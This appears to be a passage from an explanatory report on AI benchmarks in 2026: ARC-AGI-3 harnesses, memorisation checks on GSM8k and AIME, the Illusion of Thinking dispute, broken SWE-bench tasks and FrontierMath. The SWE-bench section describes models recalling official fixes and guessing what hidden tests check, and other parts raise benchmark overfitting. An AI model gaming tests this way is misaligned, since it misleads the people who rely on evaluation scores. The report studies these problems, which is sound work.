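The gap between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's higher score reflects both a better model and a harness that keeps the model's reasoning. Sol's harness discarded its reasoning, so the fair comparison is with the 62.7% Astra scored under the same condition. That is still an eightfold improvement in about two months.

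It would also be fair to compare the two models with the adapter, but Sol has no published adapter score on the semi-private games. An estimate of roughly 30% has circulated, but no published test appears to support it. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's own experiment on the 25 public games, where Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with its reasoning kept and compaction switched on. Sol's semi-private score of 7.8% would rise to about 22% if the two settings multiplied it by the same factor, or to about 33% if they added the same number of points. So 30% is a reasonable guess, and Astra would still be far ahead.

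Generalizing from results on the public games is risky, because ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as harder, and Sol's scores in the official harness fit this. But in its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects higher scores on the semi-private set.

### Who made the adapter

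Several writers described the adapter as OpenAI's. The programmer Simon Willison called it "OpenAI's custom" harness, and Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, called it OpenAI-specific. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers.

The foundation's documents contradict this. Its testing policy lists the Provider Adapter as one of the foundation's two test conditions. In this condition, a model uses memory features designed by its provider. OpenAI made the features Astra used, but the foundation set the conditions and ran the test. The foundation can test a rival's models with the rival's own features, so the rival doesn't need access to OpenAI's. The Next Web also called the adapter OpenAI's, but noted that any developer can use the features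 through OpenAI's public interface.

OpenAI may have caused some of the confusion, since its footnote refers to "our responses API harness". The mistake could lead readers to conclude that OpenAI built special software to pass this test. The foundation would have rejected such a harness under the rule Chollet gave in July.

### Learning within a game

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score doesn't show the size of this lead because the extra credit for beating the baseline is capped at 15%.

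The comparison favours a player who thinks for a long time between moves. Human testers had limited time and earned a bonus for each game they completed, and pressing a key to see what happened often took them less time than thinking it through. Astra's reasoning between moves didn't count against it. It wasn't deliberately saving moves to get a better score, though, because models don't know how the test will score them, according to OpenAI.

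Fewer moves could mean that Astra learned the rules faster than people, or that it already knew something about games of this kind. The gap between the two harnesses is good evidence that it learned a lot during play. At high effort, its score fell from 99.9% to 54.8% without the adapter's memory. A player who knew the rules in advance would lose little without memory of earlier turns, because it could win many games from the current screen alone. Some of the information Astra lost must have been plans or objects that had moved out of view, but much of it was probably rules it had discovered in the game.

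Astra's notes also contain information that it must have got by playing, because the prompt doesn't include it. In the game S5I5, it gave each mechanism a number based on its colour and wrote its plans in its own shorthand. One note lists three steps: extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to length 2, then shorten mechanism 8 to length 1. Another records where to click on the screen to work each control. In WA30, it recorded the turn number, the player's position, which way the player was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing. The foundation had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes more precise and compact.

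In a separate run, the foundation let Astra write and execute programs in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of the groups that had helped to probe the benchmark for weaknesses. For TU93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and one that modelled the patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen, so that Astra could notice when it had a rule wrong. A person might investigate an unfamiliar machine in much the same way, but the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The foundation attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

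### Practice on similar games

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether it trained Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. It says in its announcement that the changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this describes the harness, not the training. The foundation released the public games more than five months before Astra, so OpenAI had time to make similar ones.

The best outside evidence on such practice concerns Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's record-holder from July. The Decoder reports Opus 5's results on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built on common rules before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar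 way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from familiarity with a type of game, and step 3 of the inference to AGI is weaker for that model. Nobody seems to have published a Witness score for Astra. One would be useful, especially on the games with unusual combinations of rules.

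The foundation looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. If the usual gap between the two narrows over time, the semi-private games may have leaked, or developers may have prepared too closely for them. The foundation also requires providers to agree not to retain its test data. But neither measure would reliably detect training on thousands of invented games, because this could raise both scores together.

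### Which score to use

The case for the Standard score is that every model gets the same minimal interface, so differences in the results are easier to attribute to the models. Outsiders can also read the notes to see what information a model had. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is reasonable because the prompt tells the model that its reply will be available on the next turn, and a highly intelligent player with no other memory would soon learn to write everything down.

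However, the same interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to reason in private and keep that reasoning throughout a task. A model that usually explains itself in its replies would lose less in the Standard harness without being any better at learning. The Decoder also raised the possibility that, for the July results, the foundation tested Sol through an older kind of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had, which would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

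The adapter score is more useful to customers because they can switch on the same features, which ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex already use. OpenAI sells the memory features along with the model, so a customer can buy the whole system that the foundation tested, despite The Next Web's objection that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system while "the thing on sale is a model". The system may soon change, though. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes across a long job and search its earlier work, and it planned to make this the default within weeks.

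The adapter also allows a fairer comparison with people, who could remember their own thoughts while they played. It is more like the short-sighted pupil's glasses in the earlier example than a sheet of worked examples, because it preserves what the model has found out and adds nothing about the games. However, outsiders can't read the stored reasoning to confirm this.

OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If the semi-private games are about as hard, Astra's Standard score is higher than the average tester's, even though Astra had to rely on its own notes.

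### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

The foundation called Astra a step change in what frontier models can do, and its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the foundation did not call Astra AGI, and it stood by its March warning that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI.

Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the real world. Their format is tightly bounded, and they are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result and a single experiment can settle a question. In ordinary life, an advertisement may work in one town and fail in the next, and it can take hundreds of trials to find out why. The games are also closed-ended, because each level has a designed winning state and the game detects when a player reaches it. A scientist or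 company founder often has to decide what would count as success.

These are gaps at step 3. Astra's scores are strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games with fixed rules, but little evidence about how it handles problems with unreliable feedback or no agreed goal. It might handle those well too, and the foundation claims only that this test can't show it.

### Scores since September

Other developers soon caught up. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores up to 20 November.

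| Date listed (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.2% | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 5.81% |
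| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The top five scores are within 2.6 points of each other, less than two games are worth. The top models have therefore nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3, eight months after the best scores were below 1%. The benchmark still separates other models that score similarly on the older puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

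The foundation's results page doesn't name the harness for each score, so some of that difference may come from how the harnesses handle memory. Astra's 99.95% is the adapter result, and the other scores near 100% probably are too. Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% is higher than Astra's score in the Standard harness but well below Astra's score in the adapter. In September the foundation promised to label the two conditions clearly on its leaderboard, and it should do the same wherever it publishes scores.

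The table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. A conflict between Anthropic's data-retention terms and the foundation's rules reportedly delayed verified tests of Fable 5. The Decoder, citing ARC Prize, puts Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%.

The foundation doesn't appear to have announced a successor to ARC-AGI-3 by December 2026. Its policy is to release a new version roughly once a year, partly because every test exposes the semi-private games a little more, so the next would be due around March 2027. The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A human baseline would be harder to set for either. The foundation could recruit people in San Francisco to play its games, but few of them could show how well a person invents something new or improves an AI system.

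## Familiar tests remade with unseen questions

ARC-AGI-3 gives a model an unfamiliar kind of task, so it mainly tests step 3 of the inference from a score to AGI, whether an ability extends beyond the original test. Researchers can check step 2, whether a score reflects ability or preparation, more simply. They write new questions that need the same skill and are about as hard as the old ones, give both sets to the same model, and compare the scores. A model that does worse on the new set may have been remembering the old one. The same check distinguished the first two chemistry pupils.

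### What has to stay the same

A lower score on the new questions is evidence of memorisation only if the old questions weren't easier for some other reason. It's hard to judge whether two sets of questions are equally difficult just by reading them, so researchers need a control group that can't have memorised either set, such as people who have seen neither, or models that finished training before the old test came out. If a model falls from 90% to 80% while the control group falls from 70% to 68%, harder questions account for roughly 2 points of the model's 10-point drop. This estimate is approximate because a harder test doesn't affect strong and weak test-takers equally.

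The prompt, tools, reasoning effort and marking also have to match. The new set shouldn't consist of questions that models got wrong, because then scores would fall even if no model had memorised anything. Both sets need to be large. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance.

Even in a perfect comparison, the drop in score is smaller than the share of old questions that the model memorised. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the old answers and has a probability *s* of solving any other question. It should score *m* + (1 − *m*)*s* on the old set and *s* on the new one, so the drop is *m*(1 − *s*). If *m* is 25%, a weak model with *s* = 40% drops by 15 points, but a strong one with *s* = 93% drops by less than 2, because it would have solved most of the memorised questions anyway. The design therefore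 detects memorisation well in weak models but poorly in strong ones.

### Fresh school mathematics

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is the best-controlled example. It remade GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one problem, a man sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. By 2024 the best models scored over 95%, but the questions had been online for three years.

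The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. The company Scale AI paid people to write them without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to invent a new one with a set number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out the problem if the two answers differed. It also discarded some problems so that the answers would be about as large as in GSM8k, since big numbers are harder for models.

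The team checked the match in several ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 new ones. The new set was therefore about as hard as the old one, or slightly easier.
- Two language models from before GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. This sounds like the ideal control, but the GPT-2 model in the published results solved less than 1% of either set, so it could hardly have shown a difference.

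The table gives some of the results, including the largest drop and the largest gain.

| Model | GSM8k (old) | GSM1k (new) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

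By the formula above, Yi-6B-Chat's drop is what we would expect if it had memorised about 12% of the old questions, and Math-Shepherd's if it had memorised about 29%. But both models also solved many problems they can't have seen, so memorisation doesn't explain all their correct answers. Phi-2, a small model whose score dropped by 6 points, still got just over half of the new problems right.

The largest commercial models showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or that the models had learned enough arithmetic to solve the problems without memorised answers. They favour the second explanation because scores dropped for nearly every size of Mistral's models except the largest, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of its models. By the formula, memorising a quarter of GSM8k would have raised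 GPT-4o's score by only about 1.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 1 point. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o could do school arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out that the model had seen the test.

Individual figures also depend on the prompt. When the team changed the worked examples and the wording of the answer, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's gain disappeared. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from 18.7% to 76.0% on the old questions, probably because the automatic marker could not read its answers under the earlier prompt, and the model's 3.1-point gain on the new questions became a 6.4-point drop. The pattern across families of models is more reliable than the figure for any one model.

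Memorised questions explain only part of the drop. Models that gave the text of GSM8k a higher probability, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot, even though it did not give the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded the correct chains of reasoning for GSM8k without showing it the questions. A developer can also overfit a model by collecting similar problems for training, or by trying many versions and releasing the one with the best score.

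### New names, numbers and irrelevant details

Researchers can also edit the old questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This keeps the reasoning steps the same, which newly written questions can't guarantee, but it tests a narrower range of problems.

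GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original 100 questions and averaged 94.9% on the new versions. The score of o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, rose by 1.5 points. The largest reported drop was Gemma-7b's, from 50.0% to 25.6%, but this may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same 25.6% for a differently trained version of Gemma. Phi-2 had the largest drop without this problem, from 53.0% to 41.4%. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names, which made little difference.

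Statisticians have disputed whether most of these drops are real. With only 100 original questions, Phi-2's 53% score on them has a standard error of 5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' preferred test. In their favour, 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on a typical edited set. But all 25 answered the same 100 originals, so nearly every model would show a drop if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier. The team doesn't appear to have had people solve both versions to check this.

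The researchers then made the questions longer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the task is to find the price of an hour-long call ($31). A longer version lowers the rate again after 25 minutes, making the price $24. The longest also takes 25% off bills over $10, making it $18. With two extra conditions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.0%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 37.5%. The accuracy of o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the study, rose slightly from 92.7% to 94.0%. The longer questions are harder for people too, so the drops aren't evidence of memorisation.

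The most striking drops came from adding an irrelevant detail to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Phi-3-mini scored over 65 points lower on this set than on the original questions. o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 77.4%, one of the smallest drops among the strong models. Adding eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt hardly helped several models, though some weaker ones improved a lot.

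Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The kiwi answers seem to fit that explanation. School problems rarely include useless information, so a model that has read thousands of them could learn that every number belongs in the calculation. But children could learn the same thing from the same problems, and the paper gives no human scores for comparison. Some of the questions are also ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might wonder why the question mentions it.

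### Whether the drops persist in reasoning models

GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic tested models from 2024 and earlier, so they can't show whether newer reasoning models have the same weakness. o1-preview's results suggest that by late 2024, reasoning before answering had largely removed models' trouble with new numbers and longer questions, and had reduced their trouble with irrelevant details. Later evidence is mixed and comes from less well-controlled comparisons.

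The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, has new questions every year. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the 2024 and 2025 exams to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning. The models did worse on the 2025 exam, but human contestants did better, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' drop. The researchers suggest that the older questions had leaked into the training data.

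This is reasonable, but weaker than the GSM1k result. Different students sit the exam each year, so a stronger group in 2025 could explain the human improvement. Each exam also has only 15 questions, with two versions a year, so a few awkward problems can change a score considerably. A question that is easy for teenagers might still be hard for a language model, for example because it depends on a diagram.

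Models also did worse on the remade ConceptARC puzzles described earlier, though those may have been harder than the originals. These two results make it likely that some drops in score persist, but neither shows how much memorisation contributes to them.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same paper by Shojaee and colleagues became well known for a different experiment. The Apple researchers wanted to control difficulty exactly, so they used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. A model that understands the method for a small puzzle should be able to apply it to a larger one, so the experiment is closer to step 3 than to step 2.

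In the Tower of Hanoi, the best known of the four puzzles, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks. The models had to write out every move, and software checked the list.

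Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size all of them scored close to zero. The reasoning models also reasoned less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of room to reason for longer. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning doesn't generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

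*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out the answer. It attributes the failures partly to limits on how much a model can write, partly to puzzles with no solution, and partly to using the number of moves to measure difficulty.

The objection about length is right for the largest towers. The models could write up to about 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so a 13-disk solution would not fit. But the models began to fail at about 8 disks, which would take only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't directly explain those failures.

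Small mistakes might explain part of the collapse in scores. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of completing 31 moves without an error, but only an 8% chance of completing 255. Its score would fall sharply even though its accuracy per move hadn't changed. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, and got past move 100 with 10. If its accuracy per move had been the same in both, the number of disks shouldn't have mattered so much. It may have anticipated a very long answer and taken shortcuts, which would fit the comment's claim that models have some awareness of their limits.

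The objection about impossible puzzles is also partly right. The researchers used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. Under these rules, that boat can take at most five pairs across, so the puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, and any score that includes them is too low. But Claude also failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, and that puzzle has an 11-move solution.

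Claude's failure on an 11-move crossing and near-perfect results on a 31-move tower support the comment's point about difficulty. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires the solver to look ahead and sometimes bring people back. Shojaee and colleagues explain the gap differently, suggesting that the web probably contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If they are right, familiarity affected the results even in an experiment meant to avoid it. The Tower of Hanoi was a poor choice for an unseen task because it appears in many programming courses.

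The experiment shows that these models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand, which fairly counts against them, but it doesn't show that they couldn't understand the procedures. A better test would let the model answer with a short program that prints the moves, and would use only puzzles known to have a solution. The comment recommends both changes. All the models are from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the systems behind the AGI claims of 2026.

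### Coding tests that reject correct answers

Contamination makes scores too high, and a test that rejects correct answers makes them too low. Both faults affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used widely from 2024 to early 2026.

Each task comes from the history of a real open-source project. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix. It doesn't see the tests used to grade its fix. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

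OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One set of tests covered three bugs, but the task description mentioned only one.

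The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The top score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark was close to saturation even though it seemed to have nearly 20 points left.

OpenAI also found that models had already learned some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. While reasoning, the model recalled that the setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software, and guessed that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had risen in the previous six months, from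 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from little more than the task's identification number, and GPT-5.2 reproduced one from part of a sentence. The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence because the model reproduced old code that the fix removed, which it could have learned from the project without seeing the fix. Still, OpenAI says every model it tested could reproduce some original fixes or details of the task descriptions.

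The two faults don't simply cancel out when a benchmark has both. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which have tests that reject honest solutions. Model A can fix 80% of bugs and has seen none of the answers, while Model B can fix only 60% but has memorised the official fixes for half of the tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 sound tasks | 64 solved | 40 remembered, 24 solved |
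| 20 faulty tasks | 0 | 10 remembered |
| Total score | 64% | 74% |
| Score on new, sound tasks | 80% | 60% |

The faulty tasks give Model B an extra advantage because only a model that has seen the official fix can pass them. The average of the two scores is about right, but the ranking is wrong.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, this harder benchmark from Scale AI has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while the older one used only Python. OpenAI found fewer signs of contamination in it, and no model could recite a complete fix word for word, but OpenAI stopped recommending it in July.

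OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true number could be higher.

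*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but the two are compatible because a broken task isn't always unsolvable. Some tests are too lenient and pass an incomplete fix, which can make scores too high. The engineers considered leniency the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

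The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70%. Unless OpenAI's estimate is too high, the leading model must therefore have passed about 75 broken tasks or more, worth at least 10 points. The score alone doesn't show whether it benefited from lenient tests, guessed what the developers wanted, or remembered their fixes. Much of the progress was still real, because even if the model passed every broken task, it needed 50 points from sound ones.

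OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, did not suggest a replacement. It called for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing AI. Open-source projects are a poor source of fair benchmark questions because their developers write tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion that the model is not given.

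### An index with more private questions

In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, in which 60% of the score depends on private questions or withheld answers. The company also compared proprietary models with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the models. The best proprietary model led the best open-weight model by 3 points in the previous version and by 12 points in version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

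Version 5 changed much more than the privacy of the questions, so the open-weight models' results don't show that they had memorised the public tests. It dropped three benchmarks, added two and revised others. One new benchmark is a set of scientific research tasks, and another is FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding benchmark. A model that is good at office work and bad at science would lose ground even if it had never seen a test question. Memorisation may still have played a part, since many open-weight models come from smaller companies, which may care more about a good score on a well-known benchmark.

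The questions also got harder, which can by itself widen the gap between two models' scores. The index now uses only 40 of the 70 physics questions in CritPt v2, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 every time. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and one solves 20 of the harder questions while the other solves 10. They would score 71% and 57% on all 70 questions but 50% and 25% on the harder 40, so the gap would grow from 14 points to 25.

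The gap between low and maximum effort settings also widened for individual models. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap grew from 10 points in the old version to 20 in the new one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29. A model has the same training data at both settings, but less memorisation could still explain part of the change, because a remembered answer takes little effort. Harder questions would also widen the gap.

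The individual results fit the memorisation theory poorly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists which tests are private and how much each one counts. Kimi K3.1 Pro was furthest behind the leaders on HLE-Diamond (a shortened version of Humanity's Last Exam) and Terminal-Bench-Science (a set of research tasks), both of which are public. Together they account for nearly 7 points of the 12-point gap between Kimi and Claude Opus 5.5. The research tasks were new to the index, so developers may not have had time to prepare for them, but most of the exam's questions had probably been public for much longer. If Kimi's strength came from memorising public questions, it should have done better on the exam. Kimi also led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another public test.

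Even the 12-point figure depends on what counts as an open-weight model. Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights when Artificial Analysis published the index. The best models whose weights were available scored 32, 26 points behind the leader. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, is the part of version 5 that comes closest to a paired comparison. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had been public and those that nearly all models could answer, corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones. Scores fell by only 2 points on average, and half of the models fell by 0.6 points or less. Removing easy questions would lower scores anyway, so memorisation can explain little of the drop. But most of the old questions had been private too, so models had few opportunities to memorise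 them. The result suggests that a private test can stay reliable when its owner revises it, but it doesn't show how much models gain from tests that have been public for years.

The company has also published a new sample of the questions, chosen so that current models do equally well on the public and private sets. Both sets test the same subject at the same difficulty, but developers can see only the public one. If later models do better on the public questions than on the private ones, memorisation will be the most likely reason.

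## Mathematics: from problems with hidden answers to problems with none

Even private test questions have written answers that could leak. A model that solves a problem no one has solved before can't have memorised the solution, so unsolved problems in mathematics are among the strongest tests of novelty available.

A test that uses unsolved problems works only if the problems really are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician known for posing hundreds of questions. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes the reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published solutions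 he had missed.

A solution to an open problem may still contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such solutions often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method. For example, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an unreleased model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Although the result was new, the training data probably contained much of the method.

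### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them private. Tier 4, the hardest part, consists of research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

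Each problem has a definite answer of a stated type, such as a whole number, so marking is quick. The model can run Python programs before submitting its answer. It doesn't have to prove the answer, so it can get full marks by spotting a pattern in a few computed cases and guessing that the pattern continues.

| Date | Result | Score | Version of Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best score at launch | About 5% | Original |
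| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| May 2026 | Best reported score | 48% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Astra missed only one problem. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI changed the test in June 2026 after a review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised all the scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged.

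Suppose correct solutions to the 19 faulty problems earned no credit. Someone who solved every problem correctly would then have scored 62% on the original set and 100% on the corrected one. The 48% from May would be 24 of the 31 sound problems, or 77%. Much of the apparent rise from 48% to 88% in about a month could therefore come from repairs to the test. The repairs can't explain the whole rise since 2025, because under the same assumption the launch score of 5% would be only about 8% of the sound problems.

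Epoch also didn't run every test in the same way. It first tested GPT-5 Pro by hand in a web app, then again through its usual software. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both, so its score is 13% for either run alone and 17% for the two combined.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to 28 of the original 48 non-public Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. Even if all seven removed problems came from those 20, Astra must have solved at least 12 of the remaining 13. So OpenAI's access can't explain the score, provided Epoch kept withholding those problems.

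The First Proof project takes an approach halfway between hidden answers and no answers, using problems that mathematicians have recently solved in their own research but not published. Its second round, in 2026, allowed only publicly available models. Thirty expert referees read 39 proofs from four AI systems without knowing who had produced them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) complained that the models also produced a great deal of garbage for people to sift.

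### Sixty-eight open problems

On 1 September 2026 Epoch released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that were open in August. Bloom chose them from the 652 unsolved problems on his website. He included only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. This excluded the obscure questions that account for many of AI's earlier successes with Erdős problems.

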